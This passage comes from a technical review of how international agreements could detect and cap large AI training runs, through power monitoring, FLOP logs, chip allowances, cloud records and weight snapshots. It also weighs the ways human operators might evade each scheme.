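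Even so, Rahman considers bandwidth caps infeasible, because an operator who hides chips in ordinary buildings can buy a normal internet connection. This is compatible with Scher and Thiergart's cap, which applies to declared sites where inspectors control the wiring, because Rahman is concerned with sites that inspectors haven't found. Monitoring internet traffic would probably not reveal those sites, since the data is encrypted and each site needs less than 40 megabits a second. The operator could also disguise the traffic by varying it.

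Ansari warns that if distributed training keeps improving, large runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade. Rahman is more optimistic about measures that don't depend on networks, such as chip registries, rewards for whistleblowers and limits on memory as well as speed. A registry is especially useful because training over slow links takes more chips than training in one place.

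*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) describes a draft treaty that limits unregistered clusters to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. That limit would rule out the GH200 and A100 sites in the table, but not those with 16 H100s. The draft also treats chips as one cluster if the links between them exceed 25 gigabits a second in total, but Rahman's sites use 250 times less bandwidth.

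### What a power meter adds

A meter on a building's electricity supply can detect whether many chips are working in step, which no single chip's record can show. In an ordinary run, every chip's power dips at the same moment during each gradient exchange, about once a second. In the data centre model of Kimpson and colleagues, each chip peaks at 850 watts, so a 30% dip on all 12,160 chips in the large run would cut the total by about 3.1 megawatts. If the chips instead worked in 190 separate groups of 64, each fluctuating by the same 30% at unrelated times, the changes would partly cancel, and the total would typically vary by only about 0.2 megawatts.

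A hot chip or a congested link can slow every step of a real run for minutes or hours, which changes the run's rhythm. Tests that look for one fixed frequency fail when this happens. Kimpson and colleagues adapted a method from sonar that follows a frequency as it drifts. In simulations where no one tried to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take only two readings a second.

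They also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. Over a whole day, the monitor still detected at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Varying the work this much didn't slow the chips, but it made learning less efficient. In small training experiments, reaching the same result took 93 to 267% more compute.

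The researchers simulated all these readings and chose the strength of the inference signal. In principle, the size of the swing could indicate how many chips are working in step, but the published results cover only whether a large run is present. Each site in a slow-link run has its own meter and rhythm, so a meter at one site could not show that other sites were contributing to the same model.

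Electricity records might help to find those other sites. Parshall estimates that 16 H100s with cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American homes. Few businesses have such a steady load. In one sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six were nearly as steady. But an operator could hide the chips behind the meter of a factory or large office, and inspectors would then have to visit many possible hosts. In many of Parshall's scenarios, the number of visits would be similar to the roughly 30,000 workplace safety inspections the US government carries out each year.

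## How can many chips establish the total compute of a run?

One chip cannot reliably determine how many others are in its run, so a verifier has to add up counts from all the chips. Ordinary bookkeeping could do this if operators were honest. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that reports using 80% of its own data centre's computing for inference and 20% for training, when the whole facility is working on one training run. A trustworthy total needs records that connect each chip's work to the model it went into.

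### A log that travels with the data

Petrie and Aarne propose a FLOP log, a list that travels with data from chip to chip and shows how much each chip has computed towards it. The interlock on each chip keeps the log and needs a reliable count of that chip's own operations. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before the run, the operator switches every chip off for long enough to erase its memory, then on again, so that no chip brings in results from earlier work.
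2. Each interlock creates a new session identity for its chip and sets that session's count to zero.
3. Whenever a chip sends data to another chip, its interlock puts its entire log in front of the data.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sources missing from its own log. For sources it already lists, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The counts in a chip's log add up to the amount of computation that could have influenced the data on that chip. When there are two counts for the same session, the higher one is kept. A session's count never falls, so the higher count is the later one and already includes the lower.

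The log has a separate entry for each chip to prevent double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 to get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. With the log, A already has its own entry of 2,000, so it adds only B's 1,000. The table adds a third chip, C, which does 500 FLOP and then receives data from both A and B.

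| Event | Running total | Entries in the log | Sum of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 FLOP | 2,000 | A 2,000 | 2,000 |
| B receives A's result and does 1,000 | 3,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A receives B's result | 5,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | 3,000 |
| C does 500, then receives data from A and B | 8,500 | A 2,000, B 1,000, C 500 | 3,500 |

In a real run, the error would grow exponentially. If two chips each did one unit of work per step and then added each other's running totals, each would have a total of 2,046 after ten steps instead of the correct 20.

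Because chips exchange data at every step, each chip's log soon covers the whole run. In the earlier example with 12,160 chips, the entries would be at most a step or two out of date, and all the chips together do only about a millionth of 10^26 FLOP in that time. Each chip could therefore apply a compute limit by itself. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version and calls the records "receipts". In that version, a secure processor blocks any operation that would take the run over the limit, including one that merges two results whose combined total is too high.

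The log also covers work that a chip's own record misses. Data that leaves the cluster can carry a signed certificate containing the full log. In the earlier example of a handover from 512 chips to 12,000 others, the certificate would add the first 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP to the new chips' logs. In reinforcement learning, attempts reach the training chips with a log attached, so the work of producing them counts too. Petrie and Aarne note that the log may miss work on messages that no chip ever sends, such as failed attempts at a reasoning problem.

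The log can also count more than negotiators intend, because it counts all the computation that influenced the data, not just training. Text written by a teacher model carries the log of that model's training. A small model trained on the answers of a 10^26 FLOP model would therefore start at the limit, whether or not the agreement's definition of a run includes the teacher. A session's count also covers every job the chip has done since it was last switched on, so an operator would need to restart a chip that had been serving customers before adding it to a run.

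### What the log costs

Passing around a complete record of operations would be impractical. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the record for 100,000 chips would grow by 1 gigabyte a second, or 8.6 petabytes over 100 days. The FLOP log needs only 16 bytes for each session identity and 12 for its count, which comes to 340 kilobytes for 12,160 chips and 28 megabytes for a million. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant because chips typically send each other gigabytes of data.

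That is true for large messages, but large runs split their data into small chunks. In a ring all-reduce, adding chips makes each chunk of gradient smaller and the log longer. The table shows this for the 200-billion-parameter model, with 64 chips per copy and 6.25 gigabytes of gradients per chip.

| Chips in the run | Chips in each ring | Size of log | Size of chunk | Log compared with chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
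| 512 | 8 | 14 KB | 781 MB | 0.002% |
| 12,160 | 190 | 340 KB | 33 MB | 1% |
| 102,400 | 1,600 | 2.9 MB | 3.9 MB | 73% |
| 1,000,000 | 15,625 | 28 MB | 0.4 MB | 70 times as large |

With a million chips, each would have to send about 875 gigabytes of logs per step along with 12.5 gigabytes of gradients. Real messages can be even smaller. Even with 12,160 chips, attaching a log to each 512-kilobyte buffer that NVIDIA's library sends between machines would add 65% to the traffic. Hu and colleagues also describe a mode for short messages that sends 120 bytes of data at a time, enough for four log entries.

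The interlocks would therefore have to send the log less often. Petrie and Aarne allow for data that leaves a chip in a long stream. The log at the start of the stream includes a margin for operations the chip might do before the stream ends, and the interlock stops the stream if the chip exceeds that margin. Meanwhile, the interlock holds back incoming data so that it cannot influence the stream. Holding back data would stall a ring, where each chip has to add the data it has just received to the data it sends next.

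One solution would be for the chips to exchange logs once at the start of each step, adding a margin for that step's work, and then send the gradients without logs. Each of a million chips would then receive 28 megabytes of logs per step, about 0.2% of the gradient traffic. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that some devices could summarise the counts of whole groups. With one entry for every 64 chips, the log for a million chips would shrink to about 440 kilobytes. But the groups could not share chips, because the receiving interlock could not remove the overlap.

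Restarts also make the log longer, because each one creates a new session. If all 16,384 chips in Meta's 54-day run had restarted at each of its 466 interruptions, the log would have grown to 7.6 million entries, or 214 megabytes. Sessions that have ended can no longer grow, so the interlocks could replace them with a single fixed total.

### Work that enters from outside

The log covers only work done behind an interlock. An operator could export a half-trained model, discard its certificate and load it again as if it were ordinary training data. The new log would start from zero even if the earlier training took 10^26 FLOP. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering". They propose two remedies. Under both, the interlock logs the size and hash of everything that enters from outside.

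The first remedy is for an auditor to inspect the data, or random samples of it, to check that people produced it, and then sign a matching hash. This should work well against hidden weights. The weights of a 200-billion-parameter model take up 400 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, while 15 trillion tokens of text take up about 60 terabytes. If an operator hid the weights in the text, about 700 random samples would give the auditor a 99% chance of finding some of them. Text written by another model is harder to catch because it can look like human writing, so the auditor would have to find out where it came from. Petrie and Aarne would allow small amounts of unexplained data but keep a running total to prevent them from adding up to a large amount.

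The second remedy is to admit data only if an auditor or a public blockchain recorded its hash at least a set time ago. This delays the use of earlier work but does not measure how much compute it took. In Petrie and Aarne's example, each run halts at 10^26 FLOP and the operator must wait three months before continuing from the saved weights. Reaching 10^27 FLOP would then take ten runs with nine waits between them, or 27 months plus the time for the runs themselves. Petrie and Aarne instead give ten restarts and at least 30 months.

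The delays lengthen a run by a larger factor when the operator has more chips. The 12,160 chips need about 95 days for each 10^26 FLOP, so a run of 10^27 FLOP would take them 31 months without the delays and 58 months with them. With ten times as many chips, the delays would stretch the same run from 3 months to 30. The chips could do other work during the gaps, so the operator would lose time but not computing capacity.

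For a developer in a race, that time matters. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth doing:

longest useful run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware efficiency + growth rate of software efficiency + growth rate of spending)

At recent growth rates, a training run longer than about 4.5 months would do worse than one that started later with better chips, better methods and more money. Rahman estimates that this limit would be about two years under a treaty that slowed progress sharply. A 27-month delay exceeds both limits, but it would deter an operator less if the treaty had also slowed its rivals.

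An operator could also pass data between separate, simultaneous runs. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a delay of even a few seconds could meaningfully slow this down. It would in ordinary training, where a five-second wait would double the length of a 4.7-second step. But the delay would have to be much longer to have much effect on training methods designed for slow links. In Rahman's cheapest plan for reaching 10^25 FLOP over 100-megabit connections, each update already takes nearly three minutes to send.

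### Dividing the limit among the chips

A simpler scheme gives each of N chips a fixed allowance of 1/N of the limit. For 12,160 chips and a limit of 10^26 FLOP, that is 8.2 × 10^21 FLOP each, or 95 days at 10^15 FLOP/s. If every chip stops when it has used its allowance, the total cannot exceed the limit, and the chips don't need to communicate with each other.

The hardware for this could resemble the design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025). A counter starts at zero when the chip is switched on, rises when the chip receives a valid licence, and falls by one with each operation it controls. While the counter is at zero, the part of the chip it controls does not work. Each licence is valid only for a random number that the chip has just generated, so the operator cannot use it twice. Petrie would put thousands of these counters in each chip, and estimates that 10,000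 would take up about 0.5% of an H100. The design is meant to disable stolen or diverted chips, but it would also work as a compute meter if each licence were worth a set number of FLOP. The agreement would need a conversion rate from counted operations to FLOP, because a counter might control additions or the routing of data instead of whole matrix multiplications.

Equal allowances leave part of the limit unused when chips do unequal amounts of work. If the 8,576 chips that produced attempts for Reflection AI had each done a third as many operations as each of the 1,920 that updated the weights, those 1,920 chips would have used up their allowances when the run had reached 46% of the limit. Chips that broke down would also leave part of their allowances unused.

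A more serious problem is that the counter does not show which run the chip is working on, so someone has to assign chips to runs. An operator with licences for two runs of 10^26 FLOP could use both sets of chips to train a single model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The authority could prevent this by treating all of an operator's chips as one run. But then 100,000 chips could do only 10^21 FLOP each, which takes less than 12 days, and after that the operator would have to stop using them even for inference.

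Small clusters might not need a count. Petrie and colleagues suggest a version of the fixed set that exempts chips from other rules if their cluster's combined speed is below a limit. The cluster's speed and running time then limit its total compute. Sixteen H100s each running at 10^15 FLOP/s for two years would do about 10^24 FLOP, the lowest ban threshold in the proposals, so two such clusters working together could exceed it. Petrie and colleagues would therefore set the exemption low enough that even many exempt clusters together could not feasibly reach the compute limit. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters makes tracking chips harder and more intrusive.

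### Reporting to a coordinator

Instead of fixing each chip's share in advance, a coordinator could collect reports during the run. This raises the question of how often the chips need to report. Computer scientists study this as threshold monitoring, in which several observers count events and a coordinator must raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Cormode, Muthukrishnan and Yi (2008), in *Algorithms for Distributed Functional Monitoring*, worked out how little communication this takes. Cormode (2012), in *Continuous Distributed Monitoring*, gives a simple version of their method, which works as follows for k chips:

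1. In the first round, each chip sends a report every time it has done another 1/(2k) of the limit.
2. After k reports, the coordinator knows that the run has used half the limit. It tells all the chips to start the next round.
3. In each new round, the amount of work between reports halves, so k more reports account for half of what was left.

After j rounds, the reports account for all but 1/2^j of the limit. Each chip may also have done some unreported work, but always less than the amount that triggers a report. The chips' combined unreported work is therefore less than 1/2^j of the limit, so the total is still below the limit. If the agreement allows a margin of error, the coordinator can raise the alarm once the remainder is smaller than that margin.

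For 12,160 chips and a limit of 10^26, the first report from each chip would come after about 48 days. Seven rounds would account for 99.2% of the limit and take about 170,000 messages over 95 days, half of them reports and half replies. Reporting every hour would take 28 million. The chips can work at different speeds, because a fast chip can send several reports in a round while a slow one sends none.

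Cormode and colleagues proved that any method that doesn't use randomness needs communication that grows at least in proportion to the number of chips. Their randomised method avoids this. After each small amount of work, a chip sends a signal with probability 1/k, and the coordinator estimates the total from the number of signals. By a standard statistical bound, about 3,600 signals should be enough to estimate the total within 10%, with at most a one-in-six chance of a larger error, whether the run has 12,160 chips or a million. A 1% margin would take about 250,000 signals, more than the 170,000 messages needed for seven rounds with 12,160 chips.

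Total compute suits these methods because it is a simple sum and never falls. Cormode explains that measures without these features are much harder to monitor. One example is entropy, a measure of how varied a dataset is.

The theory also assumes that every report arrives. A chip that lost its connection could keep working without the coordinator knowing. Metered licences could prevent this if the coordinator gave each chip a licence for only its next portion of work and never issued more than the limit in total. A chip that couldn't report would soon stop, and the run would stay within the limit even if no messages arrived. But the coordinator would still need a list of the chips in the run, which the FLOP log doesn't need because it follows the data.

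### Runs split across cloud providers

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which already record much of what a coordinator would need. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that these companies help regulate AI. It compares splitting a training run between providers to "structuring" in finance, where someone breaks a large payment into small ones to avoid reporting rules. It argues that if the threshold were well chosen, a developer would have to split a run among more than ten providers to stay under it, and that so many would be hard to find. It also acknowledges that combining data from several providers is difficult.

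Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, describe a way to find such runs. They make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten providers can host the training of leading models.
- These providers can record each job's hardware, running time, network bandwidth and incoming and outgoing data.
- They verify who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to each other or to a central body.
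- Developers want to finish training within about 18 months, so a method that forces them to take three years or more is good enough.

The provider first compares each job with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between machines. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as "potentially training". For a limit of 10^26 operations, the threshold for total operations would be about 10^24, so that the method picks up parts of a larger run. The second stage covers all of a customer's flagged jobs together. It adds up jobs that follow one another and simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a certain amount of data. If the combined operations or speed are too high, inspectors investigate the customer.

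Rahman and Tajdari object that this defence fails if customers can disguise training as other work. The objection seems weaker against a threshold on total operations than against a classifier that looks for patterns. As Seferis and Fist point out, a customer can add fake activity to a job but cannot remove the operations that training needs. A disguised job would still exceed the threshold and be flagged.

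However, the method flags a lot of innocent work. It adds up successive jobs without checking whether any weights passed between them, so 100 unrelated jobs of 10^24 operations would look like one run of 10^26. The speed threshold would also flag innocent work. To ensure that a 10^26 run below the threshold takes at least three years, the threshold would have to be about 10^18 operations a second, the speed of roughly 1,000 H100s. Inspectors would need to look at every customer with that much computing power, though Seferis and Fist think this is manageable because there are so few such customers.

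The method can miss very small jobs. A server with eight H100s can do 6.9 × 10^22 operations in 100 days. A job on that server would not reach the thresholds for total operations or speed, and it would have no traffic between machines in its cluster. About 1,450 of these jobs would add up to 10^26 operations, but none would reach the second stage. The second stage also covers only one customer at a time, so an operator could divide a run among several companies unless the identity checks revealed a common owner.

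To train one model, these small jobs would have to work together while exchanging almost no data. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method fails if this is possible. They considered it unlikely at large scale because the experiments they cite used only four groups of eight chips and models of up to a billion parameters. The much larger Covenant-72B run makes such training considerably more plausible.

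The method would detect such a run only if the provider set the threshold for data exchange low enough. Seferis and Fist suggest multiplying the model's size by the expected number of updates, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, ordinary training would exchange about 1.1 × 10^18 bytes in 100 days. Rahman's plan for 10^25 FLOP would reduce the traffic by a factor of 2,850, by compressing updates by a factor of 150 and sending one every 19 steps. A threshold 1,000 times below ordinary training would miss this, while one 10,000 times below would catch it. But the lower threshold averages only 13 megabytes a second, which many ordinary internet services exceed.

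Seferis and Fist argue for their method but have not tested it on real jobs. The method also needs a provider that is independent of the developer, so it would not help where governments and companies own their chips.

### What one unequipped chip can do

All these schemes assume that every chip in the run is participating in them. In 100 days, one chip without the required hardware would use up less than 0.01% of a 10^26 limit, but it could do more harm by passing data between other chips.

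Suppose two clusters each train up to the limit of 10^26 FLOP, and an unequipped chip between them averages their updates and returns the result without keeping a log. Each cluster's log would show 10^26 FLOP, although training the model had used twice that. The unequipped chip would therefore hide the other cluster's work from each log, as well as its own work. Encrypted links can prevent this because the unequipped chip has no recognised key, so the interlocks would treat its data as coming from outside and require an audit or a delay.

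| Scheme | Effect of the chip's own work | Effect if it passes data between clusters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP log | The log omits it | Hides everything on the other side, unless interlocks treat its data as outside data |
| Fixed allowances | No allowance limits it | Lets two clusters with separate allowances train one model |
| Reports to a coordinator | The coordinator's total omits it | Joins clusters that the coordinator counts as separate runs |
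| Cloud records | No provider records it | Two jobs exchange data with the chip, not directly with each other, so the data test can miss the connection |

A large number of unequipped chips would also add meaningful compute of their own. In the 100-day example, 1,000 of them would add 8.6% of the limit. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider stockpiles of such chips one of the main ways around the rules, and propose that an international body register chip factories, AI chips and data centres. They accept that some people could still obtain small amounts of unregistered computing power. Rahman warns that training methods now tolerate a mix of chip types, so an operator could secretly add older, unregistered chips to a run on monitored ones.

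Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in monitoring would replace these older chips in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began work. Until then, a total from monitored chips would be only a minimum for the run's compute.

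## Can the record of one chip prove afterwards what the whole run was?

Counting compute during a run requires an interlock on every chip. Shavit's 2023 design requires less of the hardware, because no chip needs any information about the run. Each chip stores a little evidence of what was in its memory, and the operator must later explain that evidence by showing how the whole model was trained.

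### From a snapshot to a history

The design has six steps:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's examples, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip and copies its weight shard to the operator's storage. This copy is a weight snapshot. If the timing were predictable, the operator could load different weights just beforehand.
2. The firmware computes a hash of the snapshot and stores it on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to.
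3. The operator keeps a training transcript for every run. It contains the training data in order, the code and settings, the random seed, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals.
4. The operator regularly reports the hashes from its chips, each with a hashed version of the transcript that explains it.
5. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips. They check the serial numbers, compare the stored hashes with the reported ones and look for signs of tampering.
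6. The verifier re-runs parts of the matching transcripts to test whether they are genuine, then checks whether the runs they describe broke any rules.

A verifier can learn almost nothing about the run from one shard alone. In the earlier example of a 200-billion-parameter model, the verifier would have about 3 billion numbers from one chip, but not the other 63 shards or any sign of how many groups of chips took part.

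But to lie about the run, the operator would have to find different data or settings that produce those same numbers, which would be very hard. Even if the inspector rounded each number to a single bit, there would be 2^3,000,000,000 possible shards, and a given set of data and settings leads almost exactly to one of them. Inventing the other 63 shards would not make this much easier, because the invented layers would have to pass the right activations and error signals to the real ones throughout training. Shavit considers such a forgery plausibly very difficult but does not prove that it is.

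The method can also handle the handover from 512 chips to 12,000 others, where a single chip's record failed. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights generated from a short, recorded seed. The history of a snapshot from any of the 12,000 chips would then have to go back to that seed, and so include the first 100 days. From a genuine transcript, the verifier can calculate the run's total compute, search its training data, see how much reinforcement learning it used and test the finished model.

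### How many chips inspectors need

One snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to expose it, so inspectors can leave most chips alone. Shavit gives this formula for the number they need to examine:

s = [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − H ÷ (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)))] × T_m ÷ T

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period.
- p is the desired probability of catching the run.
- H is the compute of the run, in FLOP.
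- a is the number of FLOP one chip can do in a day.
- T is the length of the run, in days.
- C is the number of chips the operator owns.
- f is the average number of snapshots each chip takes per day.
- T_m is the length of a monitoring period, in days.

The fraction H ÷ (a × T × C) is the smallest share of the operator's chips that could finish the run in time. The term in e is the probability that a chip took at least one snapshot during the monitoring period.

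In one of Shavit's examples, an operator owns 100,000 H100s and spends a year on a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. The run needs at least 4,030 chips, or 4% of the total. With 0.1 snapshots a day and 30-day monitoring periods, each of those chips has a 95% chance of holding a snapshot. A randomly chosen chip has about a 3.8% chance of exposing the run. To catch it with 90% probability, inspectors need to check about 60 chips a year, or five a month. If the operator had 10 million chips, the run would occupy a much smaller share, and inspectors would need to check about 6,000.

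Changing the length of the run barely helps the operator avoid detection. Shavit calculates that using fewer chips for longer lowers the probability of detection by less than 5%, because inspectors get more monthly chances to find one of the chips. Using more chips for less time raises the probability.

Snapshots from the first H FLOP of a run prove nothing, because the operator could have stopped before reaching the limit. The guarantee therefore applies only to runs of at least 2 × H. To catch runs at the limit, the verifier has to set H to half the limit in the formula, which raises the number of inspections from 60 a year to about 120.

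Newer chips and lower thresholds increase the number of inspections much more. The table shows how many inspections 100,000 chips would need each year, using the speeds of NVIDIA's Rubin, the thresholds from current proposals, and Shavit's other assumptions.

| H (FLOP) | H100 | Rubin, 16-bit | Rubin, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 7,640 | 30,600 | 267,000 |
| 10^25 | 763 | 3,060 | 26,700 |
| 10^26 | 75 | 305 | 2,670 |
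| 10^27 | 6 | 29 | 266 |

At the lowest threshold, inspectors would have to examine the equivalent of nearly a third of the operator's Rubin chips each year, and at 4-bit precision they would have to examine every chip two or three times a year. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only eight Rubin chips for a year at 16-bit precision, so inspectors have very few to find. More frequent snapshots would hardly help with a year-long run, because 95% of the chips involved already hold a snapshot.

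The number of inspections needed depends on the run's share of the operator's total computing power. If an operator replaced 100,000 H100s with 25,000 Rubins, its total speed at 16 bits would stay the same, and inspectors would still need about 7,640 inspections. The number grows because operators add computing power while the limit stays fixed.

Several companies or countries could also each contribute a few chips to a shared run. To catch this, an international body would have to treat the world's chips as a single pool. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, enforcing a limit of 10^26 FLOP across 10 million Rubin chips at 16-bit precision would take about 31 inspectors, and a limit of 10^24 FLOP would take about 3,100. For comparison, Shavit notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency had about 280 active inspectors in 2021. Sampling therefore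 seems practical for catching the largest runs, but not for enforcing the strictest proposed limits.

### Testing whether a history is genuine

Re-running a whole transcript would take as much computation as the original training. Shavit instead adapts proof of learning, a 2021 method for settling who owns a model. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, trains from the earlier one on the recorded data, and checks that the result is close to the later one.

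Hidden training is a harder case than disputed ownership because an operator hiding a forbidden run knows exactly how the training went, and might spend the cost of training again on a convincing forgery. Someone falsely claiming to own a model doesn't have its true history and wants to spend less than the training cost.

The compute needed for partial re-running depends on how often the operator saves checkpoints. In the earlier example of 12,160 chips training for 100 days, each checkpoint takes up 2.4 terabytes, including the optimiser's averages. Saving one every 1,000 steps, or every 78 minutes, would produce about 1,840 checkpoints and fill 4.4 petabytes. If the operator had falsified 1% of the segments between them, the verifier would need to re-run about 300 segments, or 16% of the original compute, to have a 95% chance of finding a falsified one. With checkpoints every 100 steps,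 the same test would take 1.6% of the original compute, but the operator would have to store 44 petabytes.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, look for tests that need less computation. They found that a language model briefly memorises text it has just trained on. They measure this by subtracting the model's prediction error on a piece of training text from its average error on text held back from training. The difference is usually largest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on that text, then fades. A verifier can therefore check whether a checkpoint fits the claimed data without doing any training. Testing 1% of the data this way adds about 1.3% to the run's computation.

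They also prevent the operator from freely choosing the data order. The operator hashes every item of training data, combines the hashes with a short random number, and uses the result as the seed for both the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different order. This stops an operator from designing or arranging data to steer the weights towards a chosen result, because the operator can't predict the weights at the point when the model reaches each item.

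In experiments, these tests and partial re-running exposed four kinds of forgery.

| What the operator does | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Joins the start of one run to the end of another | The weights jump at the join, and later checkpoints show no memory of the earlier data |
| Invents checkpoints between two real ones | The invented checkpoints have not memorised the data that supposedly produced them |
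| Claims to have used more data than it did | The model has not memorised the skipped data |
| Trains on undeclared data as well | Re-running the segment gives different weights |

The last forgery, adding undeclared data, matters most for a compute limit. Memorisation tests cannot detect it because the verifier doesn't have that data to test. Re-running segments detects it if the operator added data throughout the run, but would probably miss a modest amount added in only a few segments.

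The evidence also comes from small models. The main experiments used a model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. That training took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, 150,000 times less than the lowest proposed ban threshold. The memorisation effect was stronger in larger models, up to a billion parameters, which is encouraging, but it was weaker near the end of training.

Reinforcement learning is a bigger gap. The model generates its own training data as it goes, so the operator cannot fix the data order in advance. Choi and colleagues can extend the method to data that arrives in large batches, but not to reinforcement learning in general. This exception was minor in 2023, but reinforcement learning took up more than half of the chip time in Reflection AI's 2026 training.

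Dishonest code can defeat re-running too. Baker and colleagues describe training code that ignores the gradients and copies in finished weights hidden in the data. A verifier who re-ran it would get exactly the reported checkpoint. They suggest that the verifier split the code into the standard parts of a training step, run each part separately and allow only a simple formula for updating the weights. An operator could also hide time spent on other work by overstating the compute used for permitted work, for instance by declaring the same job twice. The verifier would have to look for duplicates and for calculations that don't affect the result.

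*PoTS* (2025) proposes checking the run during training rather than afterwards. An auditor tests whether each step follows the declared data and settings, and each test takes about a third as long as the step itself. The method is meant to detect hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, which the tests by Choi and colleagues can miss. Checking every step of a large run would take a lot of computing time, but an auditor could check a sample and find a problem weeks before the run ended.

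### Results that do not repeat exactly

Rerunning the training from an honest transcript may still not reproduce the reported weights. Chips round their results, so the order they add numbers in affects the answer. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two NVIDIA chips multiply the same four pairs of numbers and add the products. One chip gets 0 and the other gets 0.002. Such differences build up over many training steps.

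The verifier therefore has to accept an approximate match. Choi and colleagues divide the distance between the re-run weights and the reported ones by the distance the weights moved during the segment, and accept the segment if the ratio is small. But allowing for honest errors also gives a dishonest operator some room to cheat.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies this weakness in a related problem, checking that a company really adds the noise it promised to protect people's data during training. An untrusted AI chip computes the gradients, while a protected part of the server's main processor holds the model and recomputes randomly chosen steps. This added 4.4 to 14.9% to training time on language-model tasks, whereas doing everything in the protected part took eight to nine times as long. Because an operator could hide many small changes within the rounding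 margin, the system limits the total of the differences it finds, as well as rejecting any single large one.

Exact repetition would remove the need for a margin, and it has become more realistic. According to *DiFR* (2025), inference can already give identical results if the model, software and type of chip stay the same. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) report in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that DeepSeek has since released software that does this for a leading model, apparently with little loss of speed.

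Badash and colleagues removed one reason for needing the same chip. They worked out how three generations of NVIDIA chips round and add numbers, then wrote a program that reproduces their matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. It matched every bit in 100,000 random tests. They have not yet reproduced a full model, or a training run spread across many chips, where the result also depends on the order in which the chips combine their gradients.

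### Keeping the model secret

A transcript contains nearly everything a competitor would want to steal, so Shavit proposes checking it on a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides oversee and that has no outside connection or permanent storage. The operator first gives the verifier only hashes. Later, the operator loads the real data and weights into the cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes, runs the tests and reports only whether they passed.

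Both sides would have to trust this cluster completely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls the access to code a major downside, and warns that in some futures the code could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. It estimates that operators could start keeping transcripts within a year, but that re-running them in a trusted cluster would take one to five years of development. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists combining snapshots, transcripts and a neutral cluster as an unsolved problem. A year later, Baker and colleagues still included trusted clusters among the main research challenges.

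The cluster also has to be large enough. In the 12,160-chip example, 64 chips would take about ten days to re-run a single 1,000-step segment. Choi and colleagues suggest that the operator repeat the segment on its own chips and save checkpoints much closer together, so that the verifier has to re-run only a short stretch between two of them.

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation followed agreed rules without revealing the data, could in principle replace the cluster. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report that proving one step of light fine-tuning, which changes only a small add-on to the model, takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving every step of a 100-day run would take roughly 270 years on the same chips. Proofs about the finished model are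 much faster. One system took 131 seconds to prove most of a test of a 13-billion-parameter model's performance on text chosen by an auditor. Such a proof could help enforce a limit on capability, but it would not show how much compute went into the model.

### Finding the weights, and chips that keep no record

The firmware has to locate the weights in memory, and their location varies between training programs. Shavit suggests either saving the program with the snapshot, so that the verifier can work out the location later, or requiring a trusted server to approve each program before it runs.

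Copying the whole memory would avoid the problem but could pause the run for longer. The 12,160 chips would take about 1,200 snapshots a day between them, and the other chips might have to wait during each one. A PCIe link carries at most about 64 gigabytes a second in each direction. If the other chips did wait, copying only the 6.25-gigabyte shards at that rate would stop the run for about two minutes a day, while copying all 80 gigabytes would stop it for about 25 minutes, or 1.8% of the day.

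Exemptions are more dangerous. Shavit would exempt some chips from taking snapshots because there is no reliable test for whether a chip is being used for training. If an operator with 100,000 H100s could exempt 5% of them, those 5,000 chips could do 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year.

Better classifiers could reduce the number of exemptions, but Baker and colleagues suggest a more direct solution, making other work leave a history too. A physics simulation also passes through intermediate states, so the operator could save some of them and the verifier could re-run the steps between two saved states. For inference, the verifier could repeat a random sample of the requests. It could also require the operator to show where the model came from, since a chip that only runs a model still has the model's weights in memory. The operator would then have to explain the work of every monitored chip, whether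 or not anyone had classified that work as training.

### Why this evidence cannot stop a run by itself

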